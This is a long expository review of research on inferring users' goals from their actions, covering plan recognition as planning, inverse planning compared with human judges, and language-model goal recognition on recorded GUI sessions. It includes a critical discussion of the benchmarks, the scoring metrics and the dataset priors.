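Someone still has to write the plan library, and a user who reaches a goal by an unlisted route won't match it. A library that lists only a separate plan for each goal also lacks the joint plans people follow when they combine goals. The clerk in Rome, for example, logs in once and then does two routines, which is shorter than the two separate plans put end to end.

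### Using a planner instead of a library

A planner is a program that finds an efficient sequence of actions leading to a goal, given a description of the starting state and of what each action requires and changes. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the plan library with a planner. The method keeps a candidate goal if at least one of the most efficient plans for it contains the observed actions in the order they occurred. Other actions may come in between, so the observer doesn't need a complete record.

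The 2009 method assumes that the agent never wastes a step. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner give an example where this assumption fails. An agent starts at the bottom of an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations and walks to one of them by a slightly roundabout path. Because the path is not part of an optimal plan for any destination, the method rules out all six, including the one the agent reaches.

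The 2010 method ranks the goals instead. For each goal G, the planner finds the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O, and the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference between these costs gives the odds of seeing O:

$$\frac{P(O \mid G)}{P(\text{not } O \mid G)} = e^{-\beta\,[\,c(G,\,O)\;-\;c(G,\,\text{not } O)\,]}$$

β measures how strongly the agent favours efficient plans. This is the Boltzmann assumption again, applied to whole plans rather than single steps. The two probabilities add up to one, so the odds determine the likelihood, which Bayes' rule combines with the prior to give the probability of each goal.

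Suppose the observed action is clicking "sort by price", each click has a cost of 1, β is 1, and the two candidate goals have equal priors. A user who wants the cheapest hotel can book it in 4 clicks by sorting, or in 6 by paging through the unsorted results. A user who wants the hotel by the station needs 5 clicks either way, because sorting adds a click but happens to move that hotel up a page, which saves one.

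| Candidate goal | Cost with sorting | Cost without sorting | Difference | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cheapest hotel | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| the hotel by the station | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The 2009 method would treat these goals alike, because sorting is part of an optimal plan for each. The goals differ in how good a plan can be without sorting: it would be worse than optimal only for the user who wants the cheapest hotel.

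Still, the click is fairly weak evidence. The likelihood for the station hotel stays at 0.5 however large β is, and the likelihood for the cheapest hotel can't exceed 1, so the posterior for the cheapest hotel never rises above two-thirds. A third goal with costs of 14 and 16 would be as likely as the cheapest hotel, because the formula uses only the difference between the two costs.

To get the two costs, Ramírez and Geffner add a fact to the planning problem that becomes true once the observed actions have occurred in order. For each candidate goal, they then run an ordinary planner twice, once to find a plan that ends with this fact true and once to find a plan that ends with it false.

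As an approximation, the formula considers only the best plan that contains the observed action and the best plan that does not, ignoring how many of each there are. Ramírez and Geffner point out that if a goal has four equally good plans and only one contains the action, the formula gives that action a probability of one half, although an agent choosing at random would take it a quarter of the time. In software, if a keystroke, a menu item and an icon undo a mistake equally quickly, the formula will therefore overstate the probability that a user chooses the menu.

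### Results on artificial agents

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six simulated domains, giving it between 10 and 100 percent of the observable actions in each plan. When the planner computed costs exactly and the method had at least half of the actions, the true goal was always among the top-ranked goals. With 10 percent of the actions, the true goal was among them in 75 to 100 percent of problems, depending on the domain.

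Several goals often tied for first place, though. In one domain, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, and after the method had seen a tenth of the plan, six words were still tied on average. In the domain closest to an interaction log, a hacker scans and attacks servers, and the possible goals are about 15 combinations of break-in, vandalism and theft. Half of the actions were enough to single out the right combination. In a simulated kitchen, the method had to choose between breakfast, lunch and dinner by seeing only which objects and appliances the agent used. Even when all of those actions were visible, an average of 1.47 meals tied for first place.

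Computing exact costs took 20 to 35 minutes for a problem with the lettered blocks. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took less than a minute but was less reliable. Given 10 percent of the actions, it never ranked the true word first, and given all of them, it did so only 73 percent of the time. The first plan found may be far from the lowest-cost one, and any error in a cost directly affects the likelihood.

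In four of the six domains, the agents followed optimal plans. These tests show that the method can recover the goal of an agent that behaves as the method assumes, which is a useful check on the algorithm but provides little evidence about people. The other two domains used suboptimal plans, which made the test harder, but the agents were still simulated. Scoring against the hidden goal can also penalise the right conclusion from a click. For example, a user who wants the station hotel may happen to sort by price. The method will then rank the cheapest hotel first, which counts as a mistake under this scoring.

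### Inverse planning compared with human judges

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, asked whether people infer goals in a similar way. In their models, an agent incurs a small penalty for every move until it reaches its goal. It usually chooses the move with the lowest expected future penalty, but sometimes chooses a worse one. Applying Bayes' rule to this model gives the probability of each goal after each move. Unlike the planner-based method, this approach needs a record without gaps, but it can represent an agent that changes goals.

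The study compared four goal-recognition algorithms. The first assumes the agent has a single fixed goal, the second allows the goal to change along the way, and the third allows the agent to stop at a subgoal before the final goal. The fourth is a simple rule of thumb that takes the goal to be whatever the agent most recently moved towards.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a grid with three marked destinations and a wall. The researchers told them that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. When each animation paused, participants rated how likely each destination was. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and rated how likely each destination was to have been the goal at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by the same alien and judged which of two routes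 it would take from a new starting point. The table shows how closely each version's predictions correlated with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Version | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| most recent move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

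The 0.97 in the first experiment is only slightly higher than the rule of thumb's 0.96. In most animations the dot's last move points at its destination, so almost any sensible method gets them right. Trials in which the last few moves fit two destinations equally well are more informative. In some of these, the dot walked around a wall that had a gap. People then rated the upper destination nearly twice as likely as the lower one, because a dot heading for the lower one would have gone through the gap. The inverse-planning versions also favoured the upper destination, while the rule of thumb gave the two about equal ratings. People were using a route that the dot hadn't taken, and a log that omits the options on the screen lacks this kind of information.

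The third experiment addresses the problem that an observer can explain any path perfectly by adding a subgoal for every deviation. Baker and colleagues give complex goals a lower prior, so adding a subgoal improves an explanation only if it accounts for moves that would otherwise be accidents. A large detour is better evidence of a subgoal than a small one, and a detour through the same spot from several starting points is better still. On a booking site, someone who opens the reviews once on the way to a hotel may have clicked by mistake, but someone who opens them every time, whether they arrived from a search, an email or a map, probably wants to read them.

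No version did best in all three experiments, and the best settings for noise and for how often goals change also differed from one experiment to another. Baker and colleagues found that the version closest to people's judgements in each experiment also best explained the movements on the screen. Perhaps people choose a kind of goal to suit what they see. Someone analysing a real log would have to make the same choice, with much less control over what the log contains.

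Later models widened the range of behaviour that inverse planning can explain. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, applied it to scenes with more than one agent, where one agent's goal may be to help or obstruct another that is trying to climb a hill or open a box. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents*, applied it to agents that plan imperfectly. Baker's models treat a bad move as a random slip by an agent that knows the best plan. In the 2020 model, the agent searches for a plan within limits, carries out part of it and then plans again, so a reasonable partial plan can lead it to a dead end. Someone who fills in half a booking form, finds that the hotel doesn't take dogs and goes back has done something similar. Treating the half-filled form as a random slip would discard evidence that they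 had wanted that hotel.

### What agreement with human judges proves

The correlations in these experiments measure how well a model agrees with people about a goal, not how often either is right. For example, the two people who watched a user pick a truck for its 12-inch wheels both thought the user wanted the cheapest truck. A model that made the same mistake would have scored perfectly on agreement.

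Human judges and a model are likely to make the same errors when they share assumptions. Baker and colleagues' models assumed that each move carries a penalty that depends on distance, that the agent usually picks good moves, and that moves always work as intended. They think it plausible that participants made the same assumptions. The instructions added the assumption that the dot had a goal. If an agent broke these assumptions, for instance by wandering around to explore, people and model could both infer a destination it didn't have, and their agreement would be just as high.

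The choice of task also helps. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved to move around, and to interpret others' movements, in a nearly optimal way. People have no comparable evolutionary history with spreadsheet menus. Baker and colleagues add that people's mental models of behaviour may be simpler than behaviour itself, and they call for research that compares these models with how people actually act.

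Even as a measure of agreement, a correlation does not show how close a model's estimates are to people's ratings. If all the estimates moved halfway towards one-third, the correlation would not change, but a goal that the model had rated at 0.9 would now be at 0.62, and an assistant that acts only when it is 80 percent sure would not act. Averaging people's ratings can also hide disagreement, since an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone was undecided or that half the judges were sure of one destination and half of another.

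Agreement with human judgement is still useful. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that people can infer one another's goals only because they share assumptions that behaviour alone doesn't supply. Inverse planning makes some of these assumptions explicit, and the maze experiments are evidence that people use something like them. To find out whether the assumptions hold for software users, researchers need users whose goals they know by some other means.

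### Language models as goal recognisers

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people do and why, so they may have reasonable priors without a plan library or a planner. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on about 1,900 standard problems from four planning domains. Each model received a formal description of the domain, the starting state, the candidate goals and some of the agent's actions, but no worked examples. It had to give every goal a score, with the scores adding up to one, and then name the goal or goals with the highest score.

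For comparison, the researchers used an algorithm based on landmarks, which are actions an agent must take to reach a goal whatever plan it follows. Entering payment details might be a landmark for booking a hotel. The algorithm finds the landmarks for each candidate goal in advance and ranks the goals by the fraction of their landmarks it has observed. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the true goal was among those named.

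| Share of actions shown | Landmark algorithm | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 67 | 47 | 44 | 3 |
| 30% | 59 | 69 | 37 | 32 | 7 |
| 50% | 69 | 77 | 45 | 36 | 7 |
| 70% | 87 | 86 | 55 | 38 | 21 |
| 100% | 99 | 97 | 79 | 45 | 25 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, did far better than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the tests. GPT-OSS-20B's lead over the landmark algorithm with few actions is partly due to the scoring, which counts an answer as correct if the true goal is anywhere in the set of goals it names. A recogniser that always named every candidate would score 100 percent, but it wouldn't help an assistant that has to act on one of them. With a tenth of the actions, GPT-OSS-20B named 4.9 goals on average, out of 14.5, while the landmark algorithm named 1.3.

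The size of the answer also explains why GPT-5.4 seems to get worse between 10 and 30 percent of the actions. It went from naming 4.6 goals to 2.0, narrowing its answer faster than its choice of goals improved. Gusmão and colleagues list overconfidence on sparse evidence among the models' shared failures, along with made-up reasoning and a bias towards goals in certain positions on the list.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, found the true goal about as often with a tenth of the actions as with all of them, but its answers became more specific with more actions. In the domain with stacked blocks, its average answer shrank from 5.3 goals with a tenth of the actions to 2.0 with all of them. Its hit rate there fell from 44 percent to between 30 and 34 percent with intermediate shares of the actions, and recovered to only 41 percent with the whole plan. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the model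 stays anchored to its prior knowledge and does not improve with more evidence, which is a little too harsh given its more specific answers. Qwen 3.5-9B named no goal in most problems, which may reflect trouble producing a usable answer more than trouble with the inference.

The models' task was also easier than working from a real log, because the true goal was always on the list, every action shown had really happened, and the domains had their usual names. Gusmão and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' planning performance collapsed when researchers disguised the names of objects and actions. Office program commands like ClickedLayoutRibbon fall between these two cases, since their names mean something but the model may not know what each command changes.

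Some models did poorly on long records even under these conditions. In a domain where robots move containers around a dock, complete plans had about 52 actions and each problem had about seven candidate goals. Given the whole plan, GPT-OSS and the landmark algorithm each found the true goal in 93 percent of problems, while GPT-5.4 found it in 54 percent.

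## Recorded sessions with goals assigned in advance

Goal recognition is harder when the actions come from a person, because the researcher doesn't control what that person wants. One remedy is to give a participant a written task, record the session, and have another person or a program infer the task from the recording alone.

Early collections of this kind came from the command line, where users type instructions to the operating system. In the 1990s, Neal Lesh and Oren Etzioni gave people goals to reach with Unix commands, and Nate Blaylock and James Allen later did the same with Linux. A typed command often contains much of the goal. For example, a command to delete every file ending in ".tmp" includes both the operation and the files it applies to, while a click on "confirm" includes neither.

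Recordings of clicks are now plentiful because engineers who build programs that operate software need examples of instructions paired with the actions that carry them out. Berkovitch and colleagues treat goal inference as the inverse problem, inferring the instruction from the recording. They used two collections, Mind2Web and Android in the Zoo. For Mind2Web, annotators thought up tasks for popular websites, guided by sample tasks from a GPT model, and then carried them out. Android in the Zoo is a filtered set of phone sessions whose instructions came from crowd workers, researchers, language models and technical documentation. Many other collections were unsuitable because they either contain no goals or have instructions that only list which buttons to press.

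### Comparing two descriptions of a goal

Two people rarely describe a goal in the same words, so the researchers needed a rule for when two descriptions count as the same. In their terms, one task "satisfies" another if every reasonable way of completing the first also completes the second. Two descriptions fully match if each satisfies the other, and partially match if only one does. "Purchase the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" partially matches "Purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh". "Find a large dining table" fully matches "Find a dining table for 10-12 people" if the website counts tables for 10 to 12 people as large.

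The words "every reasonable way" make this stricter than asking whether a description fits the recording. Annotators had to treat a site's layout as fixed but its content as changeable. Buying the cheapest flight to London therefore doesn't satisfy the goal of booking one for under $500, even if the cheapest costs $450 today, because it might cost more tomorrow. For the same reason, "the cheapest hotel" and "this particular hotel" are different answers even when both fit the clicks.

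People can apply the rule fairly consistently. Three of the researchers judged the same descriptions, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.77 and 0.91. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They also tried GPT-4o as an automatic judge, but its agreement with the human judgements was only 0.48.

### People and models on the same sessions

Two language-processing specialists who didn't know the collections each described 50 web sessions and 50 Android sessions. Berkovitch and colleagues also tested the spring 2024 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, and checked by hand 100 descriptions from each model for each collection. The table gives percentages.

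| Descriptions compared | Web: match | Web: partial match | Android: match | Android: partial match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people and the reference goal | 80 | 13 | 76 | 22 |
| one person and the other | 81 | 10 | 94 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and the reference goal | 58 | 22 | 57 | 26 |
| GPT-4 and the reference goal | 44 | 42 | 59 | 19 |

People did better than either model on both collections, though each human figure is based on only 50 sessions and could easily be off by ten points. The ranking of the two models on the web depends on whether partial matches count. If they do, GPT-4, which often described the goal too broadly, scores 86 percent against Gemini's 80. An assistant that has inferred only the broad goal may have to ask the user a question before it can act, but it won't act on a wrong detail, such as the wrong hotel.

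GPT-4 also tended to describe the user's steps instead of the goal, and about 12 percent of its web descriptions began with the word "Navigate". Gemini more often got the gist right but a date, number or place wrong, and on shopping tasks it copied full product names. Both models sometimes used hindsight. For example, if a user looked for news about Apple stock and opened an article, a model might answer that the user wanted to read that article, though the user could hardly have known its title beforehand.

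When people made mistakes, it was usually because they assumed the most natural reason for a choice, as in the session with the truck. They had particular trouble with shopping sessions in which the task was to take the cheapest item or the first result. But they were much better than the models at telling whether a setting had ended up on or off.

### When the task leaves no trace

On the web, the two people's descriptions matched each other about as often as they matched the reference goal. On Android, they matched each other in 94 percent of sessions but matched the reference goal in only 76 percent. Two descriptions that both match the reference should also match each other, so these figures imply that in roughly a fifth of the Android sessions both people agreed on a goal other than the reference. On the web, all three descriptions matched in 72 percent of sessions, and the two people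 agreed on a goal other than the reference in about 8 percent.

The main reason is that the phone was often already in the state the task asked for. When WiFi was already on, for example, the trace is about equally likely whether the task was to turn WiFi on or to show its settings, so the choice between them depends on the priors. The annotators sensibly chose the more general goal, and they agreed because they had similar priors, so their agreement is not evidence that they had found the assigned task. Instructions to open an app, and install it first if necessary, cause the same problem when the app is already on the phone.

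These figures come from sessions that had passed a check. Berkovitch and colleagues rejected 17 percent of the Android sessions they checked and about 5 percent of the web sessions, mostly because the participant hadn't completed the task or the screenshots were unusable. When GPT-4o judged the models on the complete test sets, their match rates on Android fell to 34 and 36 percent, and their web rates fell by only a few points. Unchecked sessions probably explain part of the drop, and errors in GPT-4o's judgments may explain some of the rest.

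*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case from AndroidControl, another collection of phone sessions. If the task is to delete all emails from a certain sender and there are none, the recording can't show that the participant meant to delete anything. For the paper, experts wrote new descriptions of 100 sessions using only the recordings, and all four systems tested scored higher against these descriptions than against the original tasks.

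However, a system scored against a description written from the recording gets credit for agreeing with another observer, not for recovering what the participant set out to do. An expert who sees only the WiFi session will presumably write "show the WiFi settings", and a system that correctly guessed the assigned task would then lose marks.

Some of the cleaning also removes the reasons for a task. One original instruction in AndroidControl reads "I'm hungry, order an olive pizza from DoorDash". Cohen and colleagues count the hunger as irrelevant because the recording doesn't show it, and they used a language model to remove such text from the reference goals. This is fair to the systems, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system can infer the reason for a task.

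### Summarising each step before guessing the goal

Cohen and colleagues wanted models small enough to run on a phone, so that screen recordings would not have to leave the device. Small models did poorly when given a whole session at once, so the researchers split the task into two parts.

A first model summarises each step using the screenshot, the recorded action, and the steps just before and after. The summary has separate fields for the relevant contents of the screen and what the user did. The model kept adding guesses about what the user wanted, so the researchers added a third field for these guesses and discarded that field. A second model then reads all the summaries and writes a single description of the goal.

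The second model needs training on sessions with known goals. In the first attempt, the reference goals contained details that were missing from the summaries, so the model learned to make up details. Cohen and colleagues therefore had a language model remove anything from each training goal that the summaries didn't support.

They scored the results with BiFact, a metric published by Caduri and colleagues in 2025. A language model breaks the inferred goal and the reference goal into single facts and compares them. Precision is the share of facts in the inferred goal that are also in the reference goal, recall is the share of facts in the reference goal that are also in the inferred goal, and F1 combines the two. Suppose the reference goal is to book the cheapest hotel in Lisbon for Friday and the system answers "book the Hotel Aurora in Lisbon for Friday". A reasonable breakdown gives each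 description four facts, three of which they share (a hotel booking, Lisbon and Friday), so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. The two descriptions don't match under the stricter rule of Berkovitch and colleagues.

The method scored 0.752 on Mind2Web with Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, a small model from 2024. The same model scored 0.659 when given the whole session and instructions to reason step by step. The much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.730 with those instructions. On AndroidControl, the method scored 0.630 and the larger model scored 0.634.

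The lead over the larger model on the web is less certain than the lead over the small model alone. BiFact scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.016, so the 0.022 lead could be noise. When the researchers used another language model to compute BiFact, the lead grew to 0.048, which makes a real difference more likely. The small model was also trained on 900 Mind2Web sessions, while the larger one had no training on the collection.

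To see which parts of the method mattered, Cohen and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| full method | 0.752 | 0.814 | 0.746 |
| no neighbouring steps | 0.711 | 0.794 | 0.698 |
| free-form summaries, guesses included | 0.731 | 0.791 | 0.737 |
| second model without training | 0.724 | 0.719 | 0.802 |
| training goals left as they were | 0.738 | 0.756 | 0.773 |

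The neighbouring steps help most, presumably because the next screen often shows what a click did. Training makes the second model more selective; without it, the model includes more of the right facts but also more wrong or superfluous ones. On AndroidControl, where reference goals contain 3.0 facts on average instead of 4.4, the untrained version's wordiness lowered its score so much that it fell well behind the single-step approach, from 0.594 to 0.528. A system therefore has to learn how much detail a collection's writers tended to put in their instructions, which has little to do with users.

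Cohen and colleagues also reviewed 20 of the method's errors. Six involved misread screens, six involved details missing from the step summaries, four involved invented information, and eight involved details that the second model dropped (some cases had several errors). Across the Mind2Web test set, the summaries lost 16 percent of the facts in the reference goals, and the second model lost 18 percent of those that remained. Most of these errors are failures to see or pass on what was on the screen. Better vision would fix many of them, but it would not have helped with the truck or WiFi examples.

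### Text, screenshots and video

The systems differ in how much of the screen they receive. *SummAct* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses only text about the elements that the user clicked or typed into. Its language model first groups the actions into sub-goals and then writes the overall goal. During training, errors on words taken from the screen, such as a selected date, count double. Without this weighting, the model described a search for a campground in Orlando as a search for hotels, because it ignored a button with the name of a campground chain.

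The sub-goals help the model keep track of how the parts of a session relate to each other. In one session, a participant looked for a car repair shop and then read its reviews. The version without sub-goals concluded that the participant wanted a shop with good reviews. In another, a participant opened a forum about work, picked a popular post about a workplace dominated by women, and saved it. The task was to save any rising post, and the version without sub-goals lost marks for answering that the participant wanted a post on that subject. Outside a study, that answer would be the better guess, since people generally save posts because of what they are about.

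*SummAct* converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures success by how similar the lists are. On unfamiliar Mind2Web tasks, the average similarity rose from 0.348 to 0.661 after training, and to 0.796 with the sub-goals and the weighting. Similarity scores are hard to interpret because two descriptions can have nearly identical wording but differ in the one detail that matters. Cohen and colleagues also object that a model given only the clicked elements has no information about what the user passed over.

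In *UI-JEPA* (2024), one neural network converts a video of the screen into numerical form, and a language model turns the result into a description of the goal. Yang, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *FC-MIR*, criticise this approach for needing a lot of training data and still doing worse than large general-purpose models. Their system, developed at the phone maker vivo, drops blurred and repeated frames from the video, joins the screens that a user scrolled through into one long image, and gives the resulting images to such a model.

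On 20 sessions from real users, descriptions based on the selected frames were about as close to the reference as those based on the full video (0.76 against 0.77). Descriptions based on the last frame alone reached 0.70, so much of what these systems recover is visible at the end of the session. But the final screen mostly shows what the user got, and several goals can lead to the same result, such as the same hotel.

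Yang and colleagues also had four experts rate the output on 30 sessions. The inferred goals received 90 percent of the possible points for being reasonable. This is an easier standard to meet than a match, since "the cheapest truck" was also a reasonable answer. The system's suggestions for what it could do next received 90 percent for relevance but 59 percent for usefulness. The experts differed widely on usefulness, with one awarding 96 of 120 points and another 48, so the average may mean little, but all four rated the suggestions as more relevant than useful.

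### What newer models add

Nearly all of these scores come from 2024 models, and frontier models have improved a great deal since. Two papers from 2026 are relevant to the problem, but neither measures how well a 2026 frontier model recovers an assigned goal.

*GUITrans2Act* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models identify a user's actions, a step that comes before inferring goals. The models are given the screen before and after each action, but no record of the action itself, and have to identify the action, its target and any text entered. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0 got all of this right in 42 percent of cases on Android in the Zoo and in 17 percent on a collection of sessions that span several apps. A small model trained for this task reached 59 and 43 percent. When Doubao-Seed-2.0 had to list all the actions in an Android in the Zoo session, more than half of the steps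 it listed matched none of the participant's actions.

The scoring used strict, fixed rules to extract the action from each answer, which penalised models that replied in free prose. Even so, a system that has only a video of the screen can misidentify the user's actions before it tries to infer their goals. An interaction log that stores the clicks avoids most of this problem.

The other paper, *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), does test how well models recover goals, but the closed models it compares are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and others of that generation. Its main contribution is data on continuous phone use, which assigned tasks can't supply.

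### Human agreement as an upper limit

Cohen and colleagues suggest that human agreement may be a practical upper bound for performance on this task. They write that different people's descriptions matched each other in only 80 percent of web sessions and 76 percent of phone sessions. Berkovitch and colleagues, however, report these as the rates at which people matched the reference goal, and report that people matched each other in 81 percent of web sessions and 94 percent of phone sessions. Using the second pair of figures would raise the proposed bound for phones by 18 percentage points, and it isn't obvious that either pair is a bound.

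A system can beat people at guessing assigned tasks by learning which tasks are most common in a collection. Suppose a collection contains 20 sessions in which someone opens the WiFi settings, finds WiFi on and leaves. Its creators assigned "turn WiFi on" in 14 of them and "show the WiFi settings" in the other 6. A model trained on such sessions can predict "turn WiFi on" every time and be right in 14 cases. Two people who don't know the collection both guess "show the WiFi settings" every time, so they agree in all 20 cases but are right in only 6.

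Suppose that 15 out of 20 ordinary phone users who do this only want to check. The model, using its frequencies from the collection, is right about 5 of the 20, and the people are right about 15. The model's likelihoods haven't changed, and its errors come from its prior, which it learned from instructions written for robots and test participants. Writers of such instructions have more reason to write "turn on" than "have a look".

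The scoring encourages models to learn which goals are common in the dataset. Berkovitch and colleagues say they expect a model to choose the most likely goal "as reflected in the dataset distribution". Their human annotators were unfamiliar with the datasets, so they had to judge which goals were likely from everyday experience.

There is some evidence that trained models learn patterns specific to the collection they were trained on. When Cohen and colleagues replaced the original AndroidControl tasks with the experts' descriptions, the two-step method gained 0.105, the larger model 0.089, and the small model without training 0.072. A version of the small model trained directly on the original tasks gained only 0.025, apparently because it had learned to reproduce details that an observer couldn't have found in the recordings.

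The two-step method, which trains on corrected goals, seems less prone to this. It also outperformed the untrained small model on websites and subject areas absent from its training data, which suggests that it learned something more general than which tasks belong to which site. But the test and training sessions came from the same project, and their tasks were written in the same way, so the result can't rule out a prior specific to that collection.

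When several goals fit a trace, the most accurate approach is to choose the one with the highest posterior probability, but that choice will sometimes be wrong. This sets an upper limit on accuracy for a fixed population of users. The limit depends on how common each goal is in that population, so it may differ between Mind2Web annotators and people booking their own holidays. A BiFact score of 0.752 also can't be compared with a match rate of 80 percent, because BiFact counts shared facts and the match rate counts complete descriptions.

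### Goals that change, overlap or fail

Assigned tasks also simplify the sessions. The recording begins when the participant starts the task and ends when they finish, so the system can treat everything in between as part of one goal. Every Mind2Web task stays on one website. *SummAct* left out phone tasks that were unclear or impossible in the given app, so that the actions would reliably reflect the goal. This excludes cases where a person tries to do something the app can't do, and that person probably needs help more than most.

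Yang and colleagues object that such collections lack interleaved tasks, such as looking for hotels while booking a flight, as well as mistakes and changes of mind. They add that an assistant often has to act before the session is complete. In their example, the recording stops after two restaurants come up in a chat. The user may then check the locations, compare prices or do nothing. Researchers can avoid some of these limits by giving people open-ended work and having them think aloud.

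*Act2Intention* uses logs from 90 people who used their phones normally, with no assigned tasks, in March and April 2024. Whenever the software detected a switch to another app, the participant filled in a short statement of what they were doing. This produced about 13,000 goals with their actions. The researchers added about 59,000 more generated by language models, but used only real sessions for testing.

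A system that works on such a log first has to decide where one goal ends and the next begins. When it had to identify both the first and last action of a goal exactly, GPT-4o succeeded 20 percent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 69 percent. Small models that Yan and colleagues trained on the collection scored between 97 and 100 percent. These high scores are suspicious because every training example contained exactly five goals and the participants had written their statements at app switches, so a model could do very well by cutting the log wherever the app changes.

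Even when the sessions were split in the right places, the best trained model's descriptions had an average similarity of only 0.50 to what the users had written. The collection also defines a goal as the purpose of one unbroken stretch of actions. Someone who copies an address from a chat, looks it up on a map and then orders a taxi switches apps twice for a single goal. If a user answers a message halfway through booking a hotel, the log marks the booking goal as ended before the user returns to it.

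## Studies that ask users what they were doing

People working on an assigned task also form goals of their own. Someone asked to design a poster may decide to try a darker background and, a minute later, to get rid of it. Nobody assigned those goals, so researchers have to ask users about them. Some record what users say while they work. Others show users an inferred goal afterwards and ask whether it is right. Both groups score inferred goals against the user's account, so the scores are only as reliable as that account.

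### Thinking aloud at the screen

*GUIDE* recorded 54 novices thinking aloud as they worked in ten programs. The tasks, such as designing a movie poster or editing an interview, had a few minimum requirements but no fixed steps or target result. Sessions lasted 34 minutes on average, and narration covers 78 percent of the recordings. The researchers cut the recordings into clips, mostly under half a minute long, and labelled each clip from the narration. They then gave a model 32 still frames from a clip, without the sound, and tested whether it could identify what the user was doing, what they were trying to achieve at that moment, or whether they needed help.

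The benchmark's main example of an ambiguous trace is repeated undoing, which can mean that the user is confused or deliberately refining their work. Undoing appears in the descriptions of three of the nine behaviour states that the models had to tell apart. A user who is exploring applies an effect and undoes it to compare, a frustrated user undoes things over and over, and a user who is debugging undoes recent steps one at a time to find the one that caused the problem. An interaction log would show the same keystroke in all three cases. The timing of the undos might help a little to distinguish them, but a spoken comment such as "why is it doing that?" would help much more.

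Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best at identifying the state, getting 44.6 percent of clips right, where guessing would get 11 percent. It also did best when choosing from four options, both for the user's immediate goal, which *GUIDE* calls intent (71.4 percent), and for what help to give (55.0 percent). When a model had to pick the right goal over each of the three wrong ones in separate comparisons, the best score fell to 65.4 percent. Real use is harder still, because a log doesn't come with four options, one of which is sure to be right. These goals are also modest, such as aligning some objects, and a model can get them right without knowing what the poster is for.

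The models did worst when users were struggling. They recognised 7 percent of the clips that showed frustration and 4 percent of those that showed debugging, and labelled most clips of both kinds as confident work or exploration. Most models also failed to detect when users needed help. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, at judging whether a user needed help, first from the frames alone and then with extra information from the labels. The last column gives the share of users needing help that each model identified from the frames alone.

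| Model | Frames alone | Told the state | Told state and goal | Users in need found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.8 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6 | 76.3 | 78.1 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.8 | 70.4 | 77.4 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.1 | 76.7 | 79.7 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.5 | 58.6 | 59.4 | 9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 34.9 | 43.7 | 46.8 | 1 |
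| InternVideo2.5-8B | 34.4 | 35.4 | 35.3 | 0 |

Users needed help in 66 percent of these clips, so a program that always answered "yes" would have beaten every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored only four points higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was usually right when it answered "yes", but it missed nine out of ten users who needed help.

Giving the models the user's state raised most of these scores, including GPT-4o's by 38 points. But the state label is close to being the answer, since the user needed help in 415 of the 416 clips labelled "frustration". Answering yes for frustration and no for every other state would be right about three-quarters of the time, roughly as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini were when given the state.

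The largest gain in the benchmark may have a similar explanation. InternVideo2.5-8B, a small open model, chose the right kind of help in 24 percent of clips, no better than guessing, but in 74 percent when it was given the user's state and immediate goal. Since it got so little from the video, it probably found the answer by matching the wording of the goal to one of the options. The same information raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 55 to 83 percent, and again it is hard to say how much of the gain came from understanding the user.

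Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the labels and the wrong options, and the researchers then tested it along with the other models. People checked its drafts and kept 89 percent of the goals and 79 percent of the items about help. If drafting gave it an advantage, that wasn't enough to put it first on states or goals, but it led by 16 points on whether users needed help. It may be better at spotting trouble, or its answers may match the labels because it drafted them. The researchers chose clips in which users turned to outside help, sounded unsure or sounded confident, so the test would have missed users who got stuck without saying anything or seeking help.

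All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones would probably read the screen better. A useful comparison would be to test people on the same clips with the sound off. If they can't tell confused undoing from careful undoing, the frames don't contain the answer, and better vision won't help.

### Rating statements written by a system

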